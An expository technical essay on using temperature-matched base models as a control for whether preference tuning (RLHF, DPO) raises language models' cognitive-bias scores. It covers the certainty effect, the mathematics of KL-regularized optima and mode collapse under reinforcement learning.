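# Temperature-matched base models as a control for the effects of preference tuning on cognitive biases

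## Why a tuned model's higher bias score needs a control

People make predictable errors in classic experiments on judgment and choice, which psychologists call cognitive biases. Language models make some of the same errors, and a model tuned to be a helpful assistant often makes them more frequently than the untuned model it came from. A temperature-matched base model is a control for that comparison. The experimenter adjusts the untuned model's temperature, a sampling setting, until its answers are about as consistent as the tuned model's, then measures the bias again. This is meant to separate a change in what a model tends to choose from a change in how consistently it chooses it.

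### Base models, tuned models and temperature

A base model is a language model that has learned only to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a large body of text. It continues text rather than answering questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model continues with George W. Bush, then an executive order, a convention on plant varieties and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model built on it, gives Bush's name and dates in office, then stops.

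Developers turn a base model into a tuned model in stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they train the base model on example instructions paired with good answers, still by next-token prediction. In preference tuning, they use judgments about which of several answers is better. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict the raters' judgments, then adjust the language model to make answers with high predicted ratings more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the language model on the judged pairs themselves. "Tuned model" below means a model after SFT, preference tuning or both. The difference between SFT and preference tuning matters when attributing a bias to the raters. Researchers can check which stage changed the bias in a few open model families, OLMo and Apertus, because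 their developers publish a copy of the model after each stage. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses these copies to follow changes from stage to stage.

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program adjusts these probabilities for temperature, T, by raising each to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1, then draws a token. Suppose a model gives answer B a probability of 0.60 and answer A 0.40. At T = 0.5, the program squares these to get 0.36 and 0.16, which rescale to 0.69 and 0.31. B's probability rises to 0.88 at T = 0.2 and falls to 0.55 at T = 2. B stays more likely than A at every temperature because raising probabilities to a positive power preserves their order.

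Entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, measures in bits how spread out the probabilities are. Two equally likely answers give 1 bit, and a single certain answer gives 0. In the example, entropy is 0.97 bits at T = 1 and 0.52 bits at T = 0.2. Sharpening is a change that concentrates probability on the answers that were already likely, without changing how the answers rank.

Tuning often makes a model's answers less varied. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) compares base and tuned versions of the same Gemma 3 and Ministral 3 models and finds much lower variance after tuning. This may not happen in every model. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models, on some datasets, give answers that are more varied than they should be. Anyone who wants to explain a bias score by a loss of variety therefore has to measure the loss first.

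### How a model takes a bias test

The certainty effect, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described in 1979, is people's tendency to overvalue a sure thing. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues turned it into a test for language models in *Instructed to Bias* (2023). In the control version, the model chooses between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000. In the treatment version, it chooses between an 80% chance of $4,000 and $3,000 for certain. The treatment multiplies both chances by four and changes nothing else, so someone who maximizes expected utility picks the same option both times. The gamble on $4,000 also has the higher expected value in both versions ($800 against $750, then $3,200 against $3,000). People tend to choose it in the control version but switch to the $3,000 when that is certain.

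The $3,000 option is the target, the answer that the bias should make more common. The bias score is the share of treatment prompts on which the model picks the target, minus the share of control prompts on which it does. A model that picks the target 90% of the time in the treatment and 70% in the control scores 0.20. The subtraction removes any constant tendency to pick $3,000, leaving the effect of certainty. Itzhak and colleagues used 504 treatment prompts and 336 control prompts for this bias, varying the wording, the amounts and the order of the options.

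Tuned models usually write something like "Option B", but the base models in the study tended to write more questions instead. The researchers therefore compared the probabilities that each base model assigned to the allowed answers after the word "Answer:". These probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1, form the answer distribution. Their total before rescaling is the valid-answer share, which is worth reporting because a very low share means that the model was probably not about to answer at all.

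### The puzzle

Using this test and two others, Itzhak and colleagues found that tuned models mostly scored higher than their base models. Mistral 7B, for example, went from 0.03 to 0.29 on the certainty effect. But Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) report in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* that OLMo-7B fell from 0.00 to −0.13 on the same effect, and *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) found Llama 2 chat models less sensitive than their base models to biasing changes in survey wording. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) tests whether a misleading hint changes a model's answer, and its results are much more lopsided. Four of five base models switched answers on only 0.2–4% as many question pairs as their tuned versions did.

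Tuning could have raised these models' bias scores without giving them a new preference. Suppose a base model sampled at T = 1 gives the $3,000 option a probability of 0.50 in the control version and 0.60 in the treatment, for a score of 0.10. If tuning only sharpens the model's probabilities, as much as lowering the temperature to 0.2 would, the control probability stays at 0.50 and the treatment probability rises to 0.88. The score rises to 0.38, although the model still ranks the options as it did before.

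This arithmetic applies only if the score comes from probabilities or repeated samples. Itzhak and colleagues recorded one answer per prompt. They used the most likely text from the tuned models and, from the base models, the allowed answer with the highest probability after correcting for how common each answer is in general. Sharpening does not change which answer is most likely, so it alone should have changed these scores little. The higher scores in *Instructed to Bias* therefore probably have another cause. Sharpening is a plausible explanation for higher scores when researchers sample answers at ordinary temperatures, which is also how most people use these models.

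### Three explanations

The simplest explanation for a higher score is sharpening, meaning that the base model already had the leaning and tuning made it more consistent. For example, West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked Llama 3.1 models for a random integer from 0 to 10. The base model already produced 7 modestly more often than any other number. The tuned versions favoured 7 more strongly, and Meta's own tuned version produced it most of the time. People who pick a random number also favour 7, so a researcher who saw only the tuned models might well have attributed the preference to human feedback.

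Rater-bias transfer is the hypothesis that the tuned model acquired the bias from the people, or the reward models, that judged its answers. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, give the usual version for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. Raters can prefer agreement, reward models can learn that preference, and optimization can strengthen it. There is decent evidence that reward models learn raters' errors. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), researchers trained reward models on questions with three biased responses for every unbiased one. Reward models with standard settings got about 1.7% of cases right on one dataset and 9–10% on another, while a method that allowed for bias in the ratings reached 67.6% and 49.2%. This shows that reward models can learn bias from feedback that researchers have made heavily biased.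 It doesn't show how much bias ordinary raters put into ordinary preference data, or how much of that bias reaches the language model.

Raters also cannot have caused every rise. According to Itzhak and colleagues, Mistral-Instruct's certainty score went up even though the model had only instruction tuning, so no rater compared its answers. The people who wrote the example answers might have passed on their own bias, but that would be a different cause.

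The remaining explanation is that tuning improved the model's grasp of the task or its format. A model can only show a certainty effect if its answer depends on the lotteries. In the tests with products and prices, DaVinci, the GPT-3 base model in the same study, chose the last option almost every time, whatever the products were. Such a model scores near zero or oddly negative, and neither score indicates good judgment. If tuning teaches it to base its answers on the options, biases it couldn't express before can appear. The best evidence for this is a side experiment in which the researchers showed Mistral's base model the format by putting a few unrelated choices before the question, such as whether to pick a white or a black shirt. Without any tuning, its certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, slightly above the instruction-tuned version's 0.29. The other base models' scores stayed low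 when given the same examples, so this can't be the general explanation either.

Gupta and colleagues found something similar with misleading hints. Four of their six base models hardly ever answered correctly when the questions were formatted with a chat template, which uses special markers to separate user and assistant turns. A model that gives few correct answers has few to abandon, so it looks resistant to hints. When the same base models were given the questions as plain text, they often abandoned correct answers.

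More than one of these explanations can be true. The same round of tuning could teach a model to read the question, sharpen a leaning it already had and give it a new one from raters. The sharpening and the influence of raters can even be the same process, with a bias of the raters causing the sharpening. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters have a typicality bias, a tendency to prefer familiar, expected text when quality is equal. Familiar text is roughly the text to which a base model already gives high probability, so rewarding it sharpens the base model's distribution. Under certain assumptions, the effect "behaves like temperature scaling".

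### The control and its mirror image

In the proposed control, the experimenter lowers the base model's temperature until its answer distribution is as close as possible to the tuned model's, or until the two have the same entropy, and then recomputes the bias score. The experimenter should use one temperature for all the questions. If each two-option question had its own temperature, changing the temperature could reproduce any change that keeps the same option most likely, and the test would be nearly uninformative. No published study appears to have run this control in full on a standard set of cognitive-bias tasks.

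The reverse control leaves the base model unchanged and raises the tuned model's temperature until its answers are as spread out as the base model's. Versions of this exist for other purposes. West and Potts raised the temperature of their tuned models to check whether entropy alone explained the poor random numbers. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, fit a temperature that brings a tuned model's answer distribution close to the base model's to correct overconfidence. They also found that the fitted temperature can grow without limit on questions where the two models favour different answers, which suggests that a single temperature cannot capture every change that tuning makes.

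If sharpening alone explains the tuned model's higher bias score, the base model should score about the same as the tuned model when sampled at a lower temperature, and the tuned model should fall to about the base model's score when sampled at a higher one. In the second test, the score has to land near the base model's, not just fall, because a high enough temperature drives any bias score towards zero.

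If tuning transfers the raters' bias to the model, the result should differ, at least when the raters' preference differs from the base model's. Suppose the base model gives the certain $3,000 a probability of 0.45, the tuned model gives it 0.90, and both give the control version's $3,000 option 0.50. Cooling the base model to T = 0.2 lowers its 0.45 to 0.27, so its score moves from −0.05 to −0.23, further from the tuned model's 0.40. Heating the tuned model until the entropies match lowers its 0.90 to 0.55, which is still above one half, while the base model's 0.45 is below it. A gap therefore remains whichever model's temperature is changed. However, if the raters passed on a taste for typical text, the cooled base model could match the tuned one closely, and the experimenter would be wrong to conclude that the raters had no influence.

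A gap between the tuned model and the temperature-matched base model should remain whether tuning added a new preference or only improved the model's ability to read the question. A base model that nearly always picks the last option will always pick it once cooled, in both the control and treatment conditions, so its bias score stays near zero. To tell the two explanations apart, the experimenter has to change something other than temperature, for example by showing the base model a few format examples before cooling it. If this closes the gap, the base model was mostly unfamiliar with the format. If the gap remains while the base model is clearly answering the question, a new preference becomes the more likely explanation.

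## When preference tuning is equivalent to a lower temperature

Lowering the base model's temperature imitates preference tuning well only if preference tuning has a similar effect. The mathematics behind RLHF and DPO shows that, with one kind of reward, preference tuning is equivalent to lowering the temperature. Other rewards change the model in ways that no single temperature can reproduce, although the difference may not show up in a single two-option question.

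### The objective and its optimum

In RLHF, the reward model assigns each answer y a number, r(y), and training adjusts the language model to raise the average. Raising the average and nothing else would ruin the model. As Korbak, Perez and Buckley explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), the best model by that standard gives all its probability to the highest-scoring answer, or divides it among the answers that tie for first place. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the model, the reference model, and subtract a penalty for moving away from it. Training then maximizes

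average r(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π(y) and π_ref(y) are the probabilities that the model in training and the reference model, respectively, give to answer y. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over answers drawn from π, using natural logarithms. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The larger β is, the more reward the model must gain to offset a given divergence from the reference model.

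The reference model is normally the SFT model, not the base model, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues note in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). This matters for a control that starts from the base model, because the mathematics below covers only the step from the SFT model to the preference-tuned one, not the earlier step from the base model to the SFT model.

The easiest way to find the optimum is to write down the answer and check it. Let

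π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever total makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Now put this expression in place of r(y) in the objective. The reward and the penalty both contain β log π_ref(y), with opposite signs, so those terms cancel and leave

β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

Only the second term depends on the model in training. Since a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only for identical distributions, the objective is highest when π equals π*. The same identity appears in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026). Perfect training would therefore give each answer a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(r(y)/β). Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the exponentiated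 reward as the evidence.

DPO has the same optimum. Rafailov and colleagues use the rearranged formula to express the reward in terms of the language model's probabilities. They make the standard assumption that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log odds of preferring one answer to another equal the difference in their rewards. The term β log Z is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels in this difference.

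For the temperature question, the most useful version of the formula compares two answers. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, write it as

log(π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)) = log(π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)) + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β

Preference tuning adds the difference in reward between two answers, divided by β, to their log odds. Temperature multiplies the log odds by 1/T. The two operations are equivalent only if the quantity added is proportional to the original log odds.

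Some papers call β a temperature, which makes it easy to confuse with T. Lowering β makes high-reward answers more likely, even if they were improbable at first, whereas lowering T favors answers that were already probable, regardless of reward. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that at β = 0.001, which they describe as a commonly used value, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely as another that was equally likely before tuning.

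### The reward that acts as a temperature

Suppose that the reward is α · log π_ref(y), where α is a positive number. Answers that the reference model finds more likely earn more. Then exp(r(y)/β) equals π_ref(y) raised to the power α/β, and multiplying by π_ref(y) gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β)

The power plays the role of 1/T, so the tuned model behaves like the reference model sampled at T = 1/(1 + α/β).

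In the earlier lottery question, suppose the reference model gives the certain $3,000 a probability of 0.60 and the gamble 0.40, with α = 0.4 and β = 0.1. The logarithms of the two probabilities are −0.511 and −0.916, and multiplying them by α gives rewards of −0.204 and −0.367, a difference of 0.162. Dividing this by β gives 1.62, and exp(1.62) is about 5.06. Tuning therefore raises the odds in favour of the $3,000 from 1.5 to about 7.6, a probability of 0.88. The formula gives T = 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, and lowering the reference model's temperature to 0.2 also raises the probability to 0.88.

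Nothing in this reward refers to certainty, money or lotteries, but it raises the bias score as much as cooling would.

### Evidence that raters reward typical text

To show how human raters could supply this reward, Zhang and colleagues model the reward for answer y to prompt x as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

The first term is the answer's real usefulness. The second is typicality bias, with the reference model's probability standing in for familiarity. The last is noise that depends only on the prompt, so it cancels. Substituting this reward into the optimum gives

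π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(x, y)/β)

Among equally useful answers, the second factor is constant, so preference tuning only changes the temperature, and typicality decides between them. Zhang and colleagues have jokes and stories in mind, where many answers are about equally good. A choice between lotteries is arguably similar, since neither option is incorrect, but a rater who cares about expected value would not consider the options equally good.

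To estimate α, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimated α (± standard error) was 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B Base as the measure of typicality and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5 Base. Moving from one standard deviation below average typicality to one above raised an answer's chance of getting the higher helpfulness rating by 17 to 19 percentage points. Using all 28,283 pairs and adjusting for correctness gave slightly lower estimates of α, 0.46 and 0.49.

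This is good evidence that raters preferred typical answers, but weaker evidence that they preferred them *because* they were typical. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, organization or relevance, and a clearer answer may well be both more helpful and more probable. Some of the estimated α could therefore reflect differences in quality that the correctness rating missed.

A second test covered four more preference datasets and five smaller base models, with 2,500 pairs from each dataset. The preferred answer was more likely under the base model in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, depending on the dataset and model, compared with 50% by chance. Most of these datasets have no separate correctness rating, so the comparison can't hold quality fixed in them. GPT-4 rated the answers in one dataset, UltraFeedback, so a preference for typical text there is evidence about an AI judge, not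 about people.

The estimate of α = 0.57 can't be put directly into the formula, because Zhang and colleagues estimated it from the *average* log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the *whole* answer, which is a sum over tokens. If all answers were 200 tokens long, an α of 0.57 on the per-token scale would be 0.57/200, or about 0.003, on the whole-answer scale. With this converted value, the temperature at β = 0.1 would be 0.97, which is hardly any cooling, whereas using 0.57 directly would give 0.15. At β = 0.001, the converted value would give a temperature of about 0.26. The HelpSteer estimates thus support the direction of the effect, but we can infer little from them about its size in any particular model.

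Zhang and colleagues use the same base model to measure typicality and as the reference model. If training instead starts from an SFT model, and raters favour text to which the base model assigns high probability, the optimum is proportional to π_SFT(y) · π_base(y)^(α/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β). Even when all answers are equally useful, this distribution combines two models. It reduces to the base model at a lower temperature only if SFT left the answer distribution unchanged. SFT often changes it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites work by Karouzos and colleagues in which some model families lost most variety during SFT and others during DPO. An experimenter who has the SFT checkpoint should therefore lower its temperature as well as the base model's, because the formula applies more directly to the SFT model.

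If raters cause the sharpening by rewarding typical text, they need not have the bias that the test measures. Raters who show no certainty effect and have never seen a lottery question could raise a model's certainty score by preferring familiar phrasing, provided that the sharpening spreads from the training prompts to the test.

### Rewards that no temperature can imitate

Most rewards don't track the reference model's probabilities. Suppose the reference model still assigns 0.60 to the $3,000 and 0.40 to the gamble, with β = 0.1, but raters give the gamble a reward 0.1 higher. Tuning then multiplies the odds in favour of the $3,000 by exp(−1), which lowers them from 1.5 to 0.55. The probability of the $3,000 falls to 0.36, so the gamble becomes the more likely choice, a reversal that no change in temperature can produce.

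Whether the order changes depends on β as well as on the reward. GX-Chen and colleagues show that two answers become equally likely when the difference in reward equals β times the difference in their log-probabilities under the reference model. In the lottery example, where β = 0.1, the threshold is 0.1 × log 1.5, or about 0.04. At β = 0.5 it is about 0.2, so the same reward of 0.1 would leave the $3,000 more likely, with a probability of 0.55. GX-Chen and colleagues checked the rule in a small simulation with two good answers, one more likely under the reference model and the other with a higher reward. The formula predicted that the more likely answer would change at β ≈ 0.13, and it changed between 0.15 and 0.10.

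A reward can also preserve the order of the answers without acting as a temperature. Suppose that a reference model gives three answers probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10. Lowering the temperature to T = 0.5 changes these to 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02. A reward that favours only the first answer can also raise its probability to 0.60, but the others then get 0.32 and 0.08. The second answer remains four times as likely as the third under this reward, whereas the lower temperature makes it sixteen times as likely.

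This check doesn't work with only two options, so the evidence has to come from comparing questions. If tuning only lowered the temperature, the tuned model's log odds would equal the reference model's log odds multiplied by the same constant on every question. If tuning instead rewarded certainty, it would add to the log odds of a guaranteed option wherever one appeared, including on questions where the reference model gave both options equal probability or gave the gamble more.

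A reward that gives two answers the same score has no effect on the odds between them. GX-Chen and colleagues stress that this holds for every value of β. Weakening the penalty makes both answers more likely relative to worse ones, but it doesn't change the ratio between the two. If the reference model gave one answer fifteen times the probability of the other, a perfectly trained model would too. The formula therefore predicts no sharpening among tied answers unless something like typicality bias breaks the tie.

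### Whether real training follows the formula

The formula describes perfect training on the training prompts. Bias tests mostly use other prompts, so their results depend on how the training generalizes, which the formula doesn't cover. Real training departs from the formula even on the training prompts. The best evidence for this comes from tasks where a program can check the answer.

GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to output either 1 or 2. Both answers earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. According to the formula, the odds between the two answers should not have changed. Across several values of β and repeated runs, all but one of the ordinary training runs ended with the model giving a single answer. In most runs that answer was 1, which had been more likely before training. The result alone would look like strong sharpening, although no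 rater was involved and the reward had no typicality term.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation. They analyse a simplified model that picks one answer from a list and follows the exact gradient of the average reward, without a KL penalty. Define an answer's advantage, a, as its reward minus the current average reward. Then the log odds between answers i and j change at the rate

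p_i · a_i − p_j · a_j

where p_i and p_j are the current probabilities. Suppose that two correct answers have probabilities of 0.30 and 0.20, and that a wrong answer has the remaining 0.50. The average reward is 0.50, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.50. But the first receives a push of 0.15 and the second a push of only 0.10, because training reinforces an answer in proportion to how often the model gives it. The first answer pulls ahead, which makes its next push larger still. This is a winner-takes-all process, and the early leader wins even though both answers are equally good.

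Sinha and colleagues describe the resulting growth in the odds as exponential, but with equal rewards it has to be slower. As the wrong answer disappears, the average reward approaches 1, so both advantages approach zero and the updates shrink. The leading answer keeps gaining, but more and more slowly, so a model whose training stops early may keep some of its variety.

They also say that the result holds with a KL penalty as long as the objective remains expected return. But adding the penalty changes the objective, and the optimum for the new objective keeps the original odds. They later say, more accurately, that the penalty opposes the pressure towards one answer and needs careful tuning. This opposition can be very weak. At β = 0.001, an answer whose odds against its rival have grown twentyfold loses only about 0.003 in reward relative to that rival, compared with a reward of 1 for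 a correct answer.

Random sampling adds to the problem because the model learns from the answers it happens to produce during training. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) shows that as a correct solution becomes rare, its chance of appearing in a training sample and its expected effect on the model both approach zero. In the usual form of RLHF, developers calculate the KL penalty on sampled answers too, so the penalty does little to bring back an answer that has stopped appearing. The two theories are therefore compatible, since the optimum that GX-Chen and colleagues analyse preserves the odds between tied answers, but ordinary training with a small β can get stuck far from that optimum.

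d'Aliberti and colleagues measured the loss on ModeBench, a set of problems with many correct solutions, such as colouring a graph, writing a Python function or planning under constraints. Their measure is the probability that two correct answers to the same problem are different solutions. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with three reinforcement-learning methods in five problem areas, and the measure fell in 14 of the 15 combinations. In Python, the model initially solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way. After one of the methods, it did so on as few as 22.

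Two interventions suggest that the feedback loop is responsible. In a simulated grid with four equally rewarded regions, Sinha and colleagues found that a standard method put most of its probability on one region. When they divided each reward by how often the model reached that outcome, the model recovered all four regions, and its distance from the ideal distribution fell from 0.028 to 0.003. D'Aliberti and colleagues stored one example of each correct solution and trained the model on them equally often, which improved variety and accuracy.

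Winner-takes-all dynamics can look like a lower temperature, since the winner is often the answer that was already ahead. But unlike a lower temperature, they can change the order of the answers, because chance in sampling can decide which one wins when several start out almost level. In the task with 1 and 2, any run that settled on 2 reversed the model's original preference without any difference in reward. A gap between a tuned model and a temperature-matched base model therefore does not prove that the reward favored different answers. If developers have released only one tuned model, nobody can tell whether a second training run would have produced the same reversal.

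Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) compared sharpening and reward more directly in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*. They trained models on mathematics problems with the same reinforcement-learning code and changed only the objective. In one condition the reward was the starting model's log-probability, which is pure sharpening. In another it was the correctness of the final answer. With sharpening, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct peaked at 63.5% on Math-500, a set of competition-style problems, but fell to 19.6% by the end of training. With the correctness reward, it reached 66.9% and stayed there. On harder competition problems with a 4-billion-parameter model, rewarding correctness consistently gave the best results, and methods that sharpen during sampling did worse than ordinary sampling.

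So rewarding correct answers taught these models something that sharpening could not. The result only partly applies to bias tests. Mittal and colleagues did not compare base models with tuned ones, because their starting models were already instruction-tuned. Correctness in mathematics is also a much clearer signal than a rater's preference between two acceptable answers.

The sharpening run collapsed because it rewarded the probability of the whole answer, which falls with every additional token, so very short answers scored best. When Mittal and colleagues left the end-of-answer token out of the calculation and fixed the length, the final score was 60.0% instead of 19.6%. Zhang and colleagues' per-token measure has no built-in preference for short answers. A rater with typicality bias, who likes familiar wording token by token, is therefore rewarding a slightly different quantity from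 the whole-answer probability that makes preference tuning equivalent to a lower temperature.

For answers longer than one token, lowering the temperature at each token also differs from raising whole-answer probabilities to a power, as Mittal and colleagues note. Suppose a model starts its answer with "I" 60% of the time and with "Take" 40% of the time. After "I" it has three equally likely continuations, and after "Take" only one. The "Take" answer then has a probability of 0.40, and each "I" answer has 0.20. Squaring the whole-answer probabilities raises "Take" to 0.57, while sampling token by token at T = 0.5 lowers it to 0.31. The two methods agree when a test asks for a single token, A or B, but they can diverge widely when a model writes out its reasoning before choosing.

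None of these experiments used human judgments of lotteries, and only one result comes close to ordinary preference tuning. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on real user conversations, with a reward model in place of a checker. The model's answers lost much less variety than in the task with 1 and 2. The average number of distinct kinds of answer fell from 4.01 to 3.96 with one standard method and to 3.88 with another, well within the margin of error. Variety of meaning fell from 0.220 to about 0.19, but variety of wording rose.

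One reason for the difference may be that reward models give continuous scores, so exact ties are rare and the reward usually determines which of two answers the tuned model favors. Even a trivial difference in score can be enough when β is small. At β = 0.001, a difference of 0.01 multiplies the odds of one answer over the other by about 22,000 in a perfectly trained model. If that difference comes from noise in the reward model, training can produce a confident preference that the raters never had.

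## How to match the models, and what matching does to a bias score

Real training can end far from the formula's optimum, so an experimenter has to estimate the right temperature from the two models' answers rather than calculate it from the training settings. The experimenter obtains both models' answer distributions, fits one temperature on a separate set of items, recomputes the base model's bias score at that temperature, and compares the remaining difference between the two models' scores with its sampling error. The worked cases below use invented numbers.

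### Fitting one temperature

When a test has a fixed set of one-token answers, such as A and B, the experimenter can read their probabilities directly from each model. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this over sampling because it removes the randomness of individual draws. The experimenter can also apply any temperature to the saved probabilities without running the base model again. Cooling the distribution over the whole vocabulary before picking out A and B gives the same answer distribution as picking them out first, because the ratio between their probabilities is the same either way.

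The natural choice of T is the one that minimizes

average over items of KL(q ‖ p_T)

where q is the tuned model's answer distribution on an item and p_T is the base model's at temperature T. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, analyse nearly the same problem, with correct labels in place of a second model's probabilities. They show that the loss is convex in 1/T, so it has a single valley and a simple search finds the bottom. Their argument carries over to this case. At the best temperature, the cooled base model's answers have the same average log-probability, as measured by the original base model, as the tuned model's answers.

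Some data give no usable temperature. The best T is zero if the tuned model always puts all its probability on the base model's most likely answer, and infinite if the tuned model's answers have, on average, no higher log-probability under the base model than random guesses. Mattei and Loureiro also show that the curvature of the fitting loss equals the average variance of the base model's log-probabilities. The data therefore constrain T very little if the base model gives nearly equal probabilities to the answers on every item, so the fitting set needs some items on which those probabilities clearly differ.

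The items used to fit the temperature should be different from the ones in the bias score. Otherwise a new preference in the tuned model will partly show up as a lower fitted temperature, and the experimenter will attribute that part to sharpening. But the two sets should have the same format and similar subject matter, because tuning may not have sharpened trivia answers and lottery choices by the same amount.

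The closest published procedure is the reverse match by Luo and colleagues, who fit the temperature only on questions where both models favour the same answer, to keep the temperature from growing without limit. On medical exam questions, this reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 25.1% to 5.4% for a Llama 3.1 8B model after SFT and DPO. A single temperature can apparently undo much of tuning's effect on a model's confidence. But this measure compares averages over many questions, so the two models' distributions may still differ on individual questions.

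A bias test can reasonably leave disagreements out of the temperature fit, but leaving them out of the bias score would discard the clearest evidence of a new preference. Fitting the temperature both with and without them would be safest.

 Pure sharpening produces no disagreements, so if the two fits give very different temperatures, tuning has done something else as well.

The fitted temperature also depends on the tuned model's own sampling temperature. If the base model at T = 0.25 matches the tuned model at its usual temperature of 1, then the base model at T = 0.175 (0.25 × 0.7) matches the tuned model at 0.7.

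### How cooling changes the score

Suppose a base model choosing between two options picks the target on 52% of control trials and 60% of treatment trials, so its bias score is 0.08. The table shows how these rates change as T falls, along with the score of a second model whose rates start at 45% and 55%.

| Temperature | Control rate | Treatment rate | Bias score | Score of the second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
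| 1 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| 0.05 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.96 |

As the temperature falls, the first model's score more than triples and then drops. Both of its rates are above one half, so both rise towards 1. The treatment rate rises sooner, which widens the gap, and the gap then closes as the control rate also nears 1. The second model's rates are on opposite sides of one half, so they move apart and the score approaches 1.

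Cooling can also lower a score from the start. Rates of 0.80 and 0.90 give a score of 0.10 at T = 1 but only 0.05 at T = 0.5, because the higher rate can't rise much further. As a rule, slight cooling widens the gap when both rates are between about 0.18 and 0.82, and narrows it when both are above 0.82 or both below 0.18.

The table allows a check that needs no fitted temperature. The first model's score peaks at about 0.31, so if the tuned model scores 0.43 on the same pair of prompts, sharpening alone can't explain that score at any temperature. A tuned score below the peak is much less conclusive. The base model scores 0.17 at both T = 0.05 and about T = 0.44, and choosing a temperature because it makes the scores equal assumes that sharpening explains the tuned score.

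The model's favourite option stays the same on every prompt in all of these cases, but averages over prompts are less predictable. Suppose a base model picks the certain $3,000 90% of the time when it comes first and 30% of the time when it comes second, for an average of 0.60. At T = 0.25, the two rates become almost 1 and 0.03, and the average falls to 0.52. Cooling the average itself would have raised it to 0.84, so the experimenter has to cool each prompt's distribution before averaging. Mattei and Loureiro note more generally that cooling makes every individual distribution less spread out but can make the overall proportions of the answers more or less spread out.

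Economists similarly dispute whether noise explains the certainty effect in people, which they usually study as the common ratio effect. Suppose someone compares expected utilities with a fixed amount of random error. The control version divides both chances by four, which also divides the difference in expected utility by four, so the error matters more and choices are closer to even. If the log odds of a choice are proportional to the difference in utility, a treatment rate of 0.60 implies a control rate of 0.525. This person gets a positive bias score without any special preference for certainty.

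In *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024) asked 900 participants to value the options and found no systematic preference of this kind. In *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) reply that valuations can be biased too. They recommend counting an effect only when the majority choice switches between the two versions. By that standard, 41% of 143 earlier experiments show the effect and 7% show its reverse, whereas a survey of the same experiments had found evidence consistent with the effect in 78%. In *Common ratio and common consequence effects arise from true preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues also conclude that the effect reflects real preferences, using a method that makes weaker assumptions about noise.

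The majority test is attractive for language models because its result on any pair of prompts is the same at every temperature. It shows no effect in the model with rates of 0.52 and 0.60, and an effect in the model with rates of 0.45 and 0.55. However, it misses any change that leaves the majority the same, such as a treatment rate that rises from 0.60 to 0.95.

### What each kind of match can reveal

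Suppose tuning does that, leaving the control rate at 0.52 and raising the treatment rate to 0.95. If the experimenter fits a separate temperature to each prompt, T = 1 reproduces the first rate and T = 0.14 the second, so the base model appears to account for the whole bias score. This kind of match can fail only if tuning changes which answer the model favours. A single temperature can't reproduce both rates. The best compromise is about T = 0.16, which gives rates of 0.62 and 0.93 and a score of 0.30. The tuned model's score is 0.43, so 0.13 remains unexplained.

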